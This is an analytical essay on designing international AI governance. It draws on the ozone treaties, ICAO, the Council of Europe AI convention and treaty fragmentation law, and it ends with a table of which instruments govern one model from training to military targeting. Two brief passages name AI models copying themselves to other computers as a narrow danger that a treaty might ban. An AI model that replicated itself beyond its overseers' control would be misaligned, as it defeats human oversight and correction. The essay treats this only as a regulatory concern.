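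The Montreal Protocol on ozone and the Kyoto Protocol on climate fared differently mainly because of what their cuts would cost. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, compares estimates for the United States. Montreal would bring Americans about $3.6 trillion in benefits for $21 billion in costs, so they would have gained even by acting alone. Kyoto would bring them about $12 billion in benefits for $325 billion in costs. Later research puts climate damage much higher, but American politicians had roughly these estimates at the time.

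A handful of companies made most CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could sell substitutes. Trager and colleagues add that American industry is thought to have backed the Montreal Protocol partly because it expected strict rules at home and wanted foreign rivals to face them too.

The Montreal Protocol also had better mechanisms for encouraging participation and updating its rules. Members could not trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund paid developing countries' costs of complying. Members can speed up the cuts for substances already on the list by a two-thirds vote, and the new schedule binds all members without another round of ratification. That last provision would suit AI particularly well, since a compute threshold can become mostly obsolete within two years and parliaments often take longer than that to ratify an amendment.

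A few firms make the most advanced AI products, as with CFCs, but much of the economy is coming to depend on them and has no substitute, as with fossil fuels. A protocol against a narrow behaviour that customers don't want, such as a model copying itself to other computers, could look like the Montreal Protocol. A protocol limiting how capable models may become would look more like the Kyoto Protocol, because the leading countries would lose the most.

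Breaches of an AI agreement would be harder to detect than breaches of the ozone treaty. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down and the emissions fell. The scientists could sample the air without anyone's permission, but anyone checking on a training run would need the company's records or access to its chips.

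### A panel without a treaty

The UN has already created the first part of the environmental model. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from every UN region and a three-year remit. Its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, came out on 1 July 2026, days before the Global Dialogue in Geneva. The report's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth in AI's capabilities. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes the panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, saying that capabilities are "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt".

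The panel also warns that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. The ozone negotiators faced the same problem and signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the ozone hole over Antarctica. So governments can act before the evidence is clear, at least when acting is cheap.

Bengio and the other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to make policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise the panel's evidence. The climate panel takes a similar approach, but its reports go to governments that have already signed a convention and meet every year to negotiate under it. The Global Dialogue cannot adopt binding rules, and the General Assembly has scheduled only one more session of it, so the AI panel may outlast the forum it informs.

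In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) compares official definitions of AI since 2019 and finds that the panel's version obscures the role of the people who design and train systems more than earlier ones did. This matters if drafters copy the definition into a treaty, because every treaty model discussed here works by placing duties on identifiable companies.

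### Singapore's proposal

On 26 September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that governments should "explore all options", including "a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". He said it was too late to call for a halt because of superpower rivalry and the money at stake. He wanted testing before deployment, limits on what autonomous systems may do, and perhaps a new institution to set technical standards, citing the UN's telecommunications and nuclear agencies as examples. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Turkey's president also called for a common legal framework. Its headline is stronger than Balakrishnan's speech, which raised the convention as an idea to explore and did not table a text.

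Academic work on the idea is further along. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, warn that many framework conventions have been ineffective and that most proposals for AI institutions rest on light analogies, with little thought about treaty design. They recommend a hybrid with a wide scope and strong obligations from the start on issues where governments already agree. Such a convention would have some effect even if no protocol followed, but those early obligations would make it harder to sign than the ozone convention was. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a similar design, a single framework with annexes negotiated by governments. One part would cover evaluating the most advanced models.

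### China's organisation

China has gone furthest in building an institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will be based. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan among the signatories. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) also counts Brazil among the founders. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that by November there were 38 founding members and China had become the first to approve the agreement. The organisation is not yet fully operating.

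A legal proposal on Völkerrechtsblog is for the organisation to start with a framework convention and add protocols, with ICAO-style expert committees, binding safety standards, monitoring and a pool of shared computing power. Reports of what governments signed describe much less. Xinhua mentions international cooperation and AI that is beneficial, safe and fair, and EconoTimes reports a focus on practical partnerships and on building capacity in poorer countries. Neither mentions audits or duties for developers, so for now the organisation looks more like a development agency than like ICAO.

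That may be what its members want. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the Geneva Dialogue, governments were the only group that put building capacity first, while most others put safety first. Kazakhstan has joined both the Chinese organisation and Pax Silica, which suggests that some countries mean to take whatever access each superpower offers. Neither of these rival clubs has a reason to turn away a member for lax oversight, though the two could still converge on standards.

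### Do companies want common rules?

Civilian regimes have the advantage over weapons regimes that they already apply to private companies through national law. They also treat the activity they govern as legitimate, so borrowing their norms doesn't require finding civilian equivalents for concepts like "enemy" and "military advantage".

These civilian regimes, however, grew where everyone profited from compatibility. An airline cannot fly abroad unless foreign controllers understand its pilots and foreign mechanics can service its aircraft. AI companies already sell across borders without a common standard, and they gain from harmonised rules mainly when they face conflicting ones. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that certified products would reach foreign markets more easily, avoid duplicate compliance costs and carry less legal risk. *The Open-Weight Paradox* likewise says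 that companies push for harmonisation when rules diverge too far, and compares this to the adoption of ICAO's standards.

The argument is sound, but it assumes that strict rules exist. Legislators in 42 US states introduced AI bills in 2025 but enacted fewer than a tenth of the bills that researchers tracked. The EU has adopted the delay to its rules for high-risk AI. While governments are loosening or postponing their rules, a company can save more by lobbying against them than by asking for the same rules everywhere. Strong domestic regulation in a few large markets would probably have to come first, as American limits on CFCs in spray cans came before the Montreal Protocol.

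Aviation also learns from accidents because crashes are obvious. Investigators recover the flight recorders, and under ICAO's rules they work to prevent another crash, not to assign blame. Some AI failures are just as obvious, such as the Hugging Face incident in July, but many are not. If the hypothetical medical model caused deaths, there would be no wreckage, and each family would see only one patient get worse. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* uses aviation and shipping as guides to tracing accidents, but concludes that AI governance cannot simply replicate existing institutions. An AI regime would at least need to require incident reports and give researchers access to the records.

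### Hijackers and armies

Civilian regimes can cope with deliberate misuse when every government regards the culprit as a criminal. After a wave of hijackings, the Hague Convention of 1970 required states to prosecute hijackers or extradite them, and ICAO added security standards for airports. An AI regime could likewise require states to prosecute or extradite anyone who uses a model to make a pathogen. Licensing could require developers to check their users and keep records that help the police, though it would not stop a determined criminal.

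Civilian regimes do much worse when a government breaks the rules. Since 2022 Russia has exported oil on a "shadow fleet" of old tankers that avoid ports where inspectors would detain them. Many sail under lenient or false flags. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, but by late 2025 it had not blacklisted the country despite Ukraine's repeated requests. In May 2025, almost eleven years after a missile brought down Flight MH17 over Ukraine and killed 298 people, ICAO's council held Russia responsible. Russia rejected the finding, and the council could not enforce it.

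Proposals modelled on civilian regimes mostly exclude military AI by design. Trager and colleagues leave it out because arms control is slow and companies build most advanced models. A Völkerrechtsblog post proposes leaving it to separate treaties. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that exemptions for defence and national security recur across the countries it studied. It also reports that governments often don't publish their rules on military AI, so outsiders cannot tell whether a country has secret rules or none.

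Trager and colleagues hope that civilian standards will spread to armies, since armed forces buy commercial technology. A US presidential memorandum of June 2026 is discouraging evidence, because it orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. A developer that built such limits into every copy of its model could lose its military customers.

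### Starting from the problem

*A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) starts with the kind of cooperation problem governments face, and only then considers which institution to copy. If governments only need to agree on one standard, such as the radio frequency for distress calls, nobody gains by departing from it and a technical body is enough. If each would gain by cheating while the others comply, they need monitoring and some penalty. AI involves both kinds of problem. A common format for incident reports is close to the first, and a limit on training runs is plainly the second.

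The essay favours narrow regimes for separate problems and presents armed conflict, especially autonomous weapons, as the subject most ready for international rules. Trager and colleagues would start with civilian AI instead. Neither approach has produced a binding agreement so far. The essay's case for separate regimes still seems stronger than its choice of armed conflict as the example, because separate regimes would keep governments from using ICAO's methods to restrain an arms race or the IAEA's to harmonise incident reports.

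Chatham House doubts that any design would work now. The United States sees no reason to let a treaty constrain its industry, and regulators lack the staff and computing power to check what companies tell them. The EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, while industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 at $527 billion. Durable rules may come only after a crisis makes doing nothing clearly worse than cooperating.

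Some civilian safety rules followed disasters, which gives this view some support. Governments wrote the first general treaty on safety at sea after the Titanic sank, and European port inspections followed the Amoco Cadiz oil spill. In 1984, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, ICAO's members added an explicit ban on using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The ozone treaty is a partial exception, since governments acted on a forecast. Officials who expect a crisis still have a reason to draft rules now, because after a disaster they will have little time and will probably adopt whatever text is ready.

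## Does the fragmentation of international law help or hinder borrowing?

*Fragmentation of International Law* (Koskenniemi, 2006) cites a count of more than 50,000 treaties registered with the UN. Specialists negotiated most of them separately, with trade officials writing trade treaties and environment ministries writing environmental ones, and nobody was responsible for making them consistent. This fragmentation is one reason drafters of an AI treaty have to borrow norms, because there is no world legislature that could extend its existing rules to AI. But it may also stop a borrowed norm from working in a new treaty.

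### What worried the lawyers

The International Law Commission's *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006) is a set of 42 conclusions that draws on Koskenniemi's study. The Commission is the UN body of legal experts that drafted the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. It took up the subject in 2000 under a title about the "risks" of fragmentation, and two years later chose a milder-sounding one, "difficulties arising from the diversification and expansion of international law".

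Critics of fragmentation feared that courts would give conflicting rulings, that governments would choose whichever forum suited them, and that the general law connecting the regimes would weaken. Other lawyers thought ordinary legal methods could manage these problems, and the International Law Commission largely agreed. It pointed out that new regimes often depart from older rules on purpose. Trade law and environmental law serve different interests, so a difference between them is not necessarily a mistake.

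Koskenniemi also warned against relying on labels. An insurer would classify a treaty on carrying chemicals by sea as transport law, while an environmental group would classify it as environmental law. A medical AI model could similarly come under health law, data protection, trade in services or human rights, depending on who brings the complaint. For Koskenniemi, two rules conflict whenever they suggest different ways of dealing with the same problem, however their treaties are classified.

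### Two ways to fit rules together

Under an old legal maxim, a specific rule takes priority over a general one in such conflicts because it usually fits the circumstances better. The general rule stays in force and fills the gaps. The International Court of Justice reasoned this way in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, saying that the right to life continues in wartime but the law of war determines whether a particular killing is arbitrary. By the same logic, judges would apply ordinary human rights standards if a medical model made a fatal mistake in peacetime, and the law of war if it made one during an attack.

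The maxim that the more specific rule prevails helps much less when neither rule is a version of the other. It is hard to say whether a rule on free trade is more specific than a rule on protecting fish. The date of a treaty doesn't help either, because the International Law Commission concluded that a later treaty does not automatically take priority over one from a different regime. It advised governments to carry out both treaties as far as possible.

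The other main method comes from Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention, which requires treaty interpreters to consider "any relevant rules of international law" that apply between "the parties". In 2003 the International Court of Justice applied this rule to a 1955 commercial treaty between the United States and Iran. The United States had destroyed Iranian oil platforms in the Gulf and relied on a clause permitting measures necessary for its essential security. The court read the clause together with the law on the use of force and found that it did not justify the attacks. Iran still lost because the court found no breach of the freedom of commerce that the treaty protected.

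Article 31(3)(c) seems to allow borrowing without new negotiations, because a court could read a vague clause in an AI treaty in the light of environmental law. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *ILC Report on “Fragmentation” is Out and Favors Close WTO-International Law Link* (2006) welcomed the Commission's findings as support for using more international law in disputes at the World Trade Organization (WTO). It stressed that a tribunal's jurisdiction is distinct from the law it applies. On this view, a tribunal that may hear only trade complaints can use other law to decide them.

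The Commission did not address which court should hear a dispute or which court outranks another. It thought the institutions themselves could best settle those questions.

### Swordfish, nuclear fuel and modified crops

Chile closed its ports to foreign ships that caught swordfish on the high seas next to its waters without following its conservation rules. In 2000 the European Community, now the EU, complained to the WTO that this restricted trade and transit. The two sides also agreed to take the conservation questions to a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. By the end of that year, two bodies were preparing to judge the same port ban under different law. Neither ruled, because the parties suspended both cases in 2001 and ended them about nine years later, after agreeing to cooperate on managing the fish. The overlap may have helped them settle, since each side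 had one case it could hope to win and another it might lose.

The MOX Plant dispute went worse. Ireland objected to a British plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea, that made reactor fuel from plutonium and uranium. In 2001 Ireland began two arbitrations, one under a treaty on the marine environment of the north-east Atlantic to obtain information about the plant, and the other under the Law of the Sea Convention over pollution. European law also covered the plant.

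Britain argued that the overlap meant the law of the sea arbitrators had no jurisdiction. Ireland had asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea for emergency measures, and in December 2001 the tribunal disagreed with Britain. It held that even identical rights in different treaties "have a separate existence", since the treaties differ in context, purpose and negotiating history. Koskenniemi asks how this affects legal certainty. The ruling also supports Legrand's warning that a copied clause may not keep its old meaning.

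In the information case, Ireland asked the arbitrators to consider a newer treaty on public access to environmental information. A majority refused in 2003 because neither country had ratified it, and Ireland lost. The law of the sea arbitrators paused their case to find out whether European law allowed them to decide it. In 2006 the European Court of Justice held that Ireland had broken European law by taking the dispute to outside arbitrators, and Ireland withdrew its claim the next year. The question of which court should decide, which the Commission had set aside, ended the case before any tribunal ruled on whether the plant's pollution violated the law of the sea.

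In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO that the European Community had stopped approving genetically modified crops. The Community wanted the panel to read WTO law together with the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which lets a country refuse such imports when the science is uncertain. None of the three complainants had ratified the protocol. In *EC-Biotech* (2006) the panel ruled against the Community on most points. It decided that "the parties" in Article 31(3)(c) meant all the parties to the treaty being interpreted, so it had to consider the protocol only if every WTO member was bound by it. The panel said it could still consult other treaties, like a dictionary, as evidence of what a word ordinarily means, but found no need to.

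Koskenniemi objected that this reading isolates successful treaties, because the more members a treaty has, the less likely it is that they have all joined another. The Commission took a looser view and thought other treaties especially relevant when they bind the same states or show a common understanding of a term. The panel's caution is still defensible, because the United States had chosen not to join the protocol, and relying heavily on it could have given the protocol some effect against the United States without its consent.

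Another WTO tribunal, the Appellate Body, had been more willing to use outside law. In 1998 it decided that "exhaustible natural resources", a phrase from 1947, included living sea turtles. It relied partly on modern environmental treaties, some of which the United States, a party to the case, had not ratified. Because two tribunals in the same organisation differed on this, a government could not have known in advance how much outside law a panel would use.

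A norm that governments leave out of the receiving treaty therefore depends on a tribunal reading it in, and AI has no tribunal of its own. Under Article 29 of the Council of Europe's AI convention (2024), governments settle disputes by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose. The European Court of Human Rights can hear a complaint about a government's use of AI, but it would apply the European Convention on Human Rights, not the AI convention. Drafters who want due diligence or feasible precautions in an AI treaty should write them into the text.

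### The case for overlap

Political scientists tend to be more optimistic about fragmentation. They use the term "regime complex" for a set of overlapping institutions with no clear hierarchy, and Tallberg and colleagues think the term already describes AI governance. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of trade, environmental and other regimes to compare this arrangement with a single central body.

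Smaller forums reach agreement faster. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 per cent cut in tariffs, but in the talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut. A central body can also fail all at once, or survive but be of little use and obstruct better efforts. Large powers may join one part of a fragmented system even if they would refuse a comprehensive treaty.

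Scattered institutions also borrow from one another without anyone's permission. As Cihon and colleagues point out, the Kyoto Protocol took its targets and timetables from the Montreal Protocol, which had drawn on an earlier treaty on air pollution. The method suited the ozone layer better than the climate, so easy copying can spread a method to problems it fits poorly. The definition of an AI system has spread more successfully. According to LexBlog (2024), the Council of Europe's convention took its definition from the OECD, and the EU's AI Act based its own on the OECD's. A company can therefore use much the same test to check whether either text covers its product.

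### The case for one central body

Overlapping treaties can work against each other for years. The Montreal Protocol encouraged industry to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments did not agree to phase these down until 2016. Holding many separate meetings also favours governments and groups that can afford to attend them. ICT4Peace's *The first international treaty on AI governance* cites a UN report finding that seven states had adopted all of the AI governance documents it examined, while 118 had adopted none.

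A central body has more influence, sometimes outside its own subject. Cihon and colleagues report that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with WTO rules. Whether similar influence would be useful or harmful in an AI agency depends on how good the agency's rules are.

Forum shopping, in which governments move an issue to whichever body suits them, mostly favours powerful states. Developing countries wanted the UN's trade and development conference to deal with intellectual property, but rich countries moved the subject to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO over their objections. Weaker actors can sometimes benefit too, as when supporters of a landmine ban left the deadlocked talks in Geneva and negotiated their own treaty.

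The same thing has happened with AI. After the United States blocked a Canadian and French proposal for an international AI panel at the G7 in 2019, the proposal's supporters took it to the OECD. The leading AI companies helped write the OECD's principles and, as of 2020, appeared to give UN meetings lower priority.

Cybercrime rules may be a better guide to what happens next. The Council of Europe adopted a cybercrime convention in 2001, but Russia, China and India stayed out. ICT4Peace attributes this partly to governments' reluctance to join treaties they did not help to negotiate. In 2024, UN members agreed on a separate treaty that reused many of the older convention's offences. The Council of Europe's AI convention could similarly serve as a first draft for a UN text, though a UN version would probably include less about democracy.

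Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could help, but that locking in a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation. They recommend watching whether existing institutions contradict each other, coordinate and fill gaps. The shared definition is a good sign, but a gap remains between the rules for civilian AI and those for military AI.

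### What the Council of Europe convention leaves out

The convention's seven principles cover human dignity, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation. Governments must assess the risks of AI systems throughout their use, give people enough information to contest decisions that seriously affect their rights, and provide a way to complain. They must also consider whether to ban uses that are incompatible with human rights, though each government judges for itself which uses those are.

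These duties apply directly to public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, a government can apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures", which the text does not define. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists the choices made so far. Norway will apply the principles, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures.

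The convention has three exclusions. Governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, but these must still comply with international law, including human rights law. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with people's rights, and matters relating to national defence. Babická and Giacomin (2024), in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, note that an earlier draft expressly covered design and development.

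The defence exclusion is itself borrowed. The Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 places national defence outside the organisation's scope, and the drafters of the AI convention repeated that provision almost word for word. Babická and Giacomin also report that the European Commission lobbied for an explicit exclusion to match the one in the AI Act. They object that the organisation's lack of authority over defence does not put armies beyond human rights law, since the European Convention on Human Rights still applies in wartime, with limited exceptions.

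The AI convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. By late October 2026, twenty states and the EU had signed, but only the EU, which is not a member state, had ratified it, on 15 May. ICT4Peace had expected the convention to take effect in early 2025.

### One model from training to targeting

Suppose a company in an EU country trains a general-purpose model above the AI Act's compute threshold. A public hospital buys a version adapted for diagnosis. Later a defence contractor adapts the same model to rank possible targets for officers to approve. The table shows which instruments apply at each step.

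| Instrument | Training | Hospital | Targeting system |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, if the company means to sell the model in the EU | Yes, with the strictest duties if the system counts as high-risk | No |
| Council of Europe convention, once in force | Mostly not | Yes | No |
| Human rights law | Indirectly, through the state's duty to protect life | Yes | Yes, but in war the law of war largely sets the test |
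| Law of war | No | Only in an armed conflict | Yes, when an army uses it in a conflict |
| Article 36 weapons review | No | No | Only if the state treats the software as a weapon, means or method of warfare |
| UN weapons talks in Geneva | No | No | Probably not, since officers approve each target |

Export controls could also affect the chips used in training or the sale of the finished model abroad, but they would not govern how the hospital or the army uses the model.

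The AI Act's drafters explained excluding military systems partly by saying that international law is the more suitable framework for lethal force. But the Geneva talks are about autonomous weapons, so a system that only advises officers is likely to fall outside both the Act and the talks. The law of war still applies to every attack those officers order, but it does not require the contractor to test the model in any particular way.

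The AI Act starts to apply to a military system if somebody puts it to civilian use, even temporarily. It stops applying to an army's use of a civilian system only if that use is purely military. The original developer keeps its duties for the version it sells to everyone else, but civilian regulators have no authority over what the army does with its copy.

Information about a model can get lost between the AI Act and the law of war. The AI Act requires the developer to document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it. Suppose the hospital finds that the model performs badly on blurred images, which would be a serious flaw in reading drone pictures. The developer might warn the contractor, and a careful army would ask. But neither the AI Act nor the law of war obliges the hospital to pass its findings to an army's weapons reviewers.

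A military hospital that uses the model to diagnose wounded soldiers would raise another problem. The work is medical, but a government could call it a matter relating to national defence. The Council of Europe's convention doesn't define that phrase and has no court to interpret it.

### Does the split make borrowing necessary or block it?

Governments made the split deliberately, and it probably helped them agree. The United States signed the Council of Europe's convention in 2024, and it is hard to imagine it signing a text that covered the Pentagon. Cihon and colleagues describe the same trade-off between wide membership and strict commitments in the Paris climate agreement, whose negotiators weakened its legal duties so that the United States could join without a Senate vote.

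Some treaties cover both civilian and military uses. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors visit both commercial factories and military sites, because governments gave up the weapons entirely. The nuclear regime is less complete because standard safeguards agreements let a state without nuclear weapons withdraw nuclear material from inspection for military uses other than explosives, such as submarine reactors. Australia and Brazil, which plan to build nuclear-powered submarines, have been discussing with the IAEA how to handle this. Governments have not given up military AI, so a treaty covering both military and civilian AI is unlikely, except perhaps for narrow dangers such as models that copy themselves.

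Because of this split, governments will have to put the same duty to test a model and record its failures in two instruments if it is to apply in both a hospital and an army. Nothing in international law prevents them from copying it from one to the other. Courts cannot use Article 31(3)(c) to avoid this step, because the article helps them interpret what a treaty covers but does not let them remove an explicit exclusion. General international law, including the right to life and due diligence, still applies on both sides, but it contains few details about testing software.

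The law of the sea offers a way to borrow norms that does not depend on a bold tribunal. The 1982 convention requires governments to make rules on pollution from their ships that are at least as effective as the generally accepted international ones. The International Maritime Organization keeps those international standards up to date, so the convention does not have to list them. A civilian AI treaty and a separate military agreement could both refer to one standard for testing models in the same way. Armies would still keep their results secret and might reject limits on what a model may do, but they have more reason to accept common tests, because commanders also need to know when the software is likely to be wrong.
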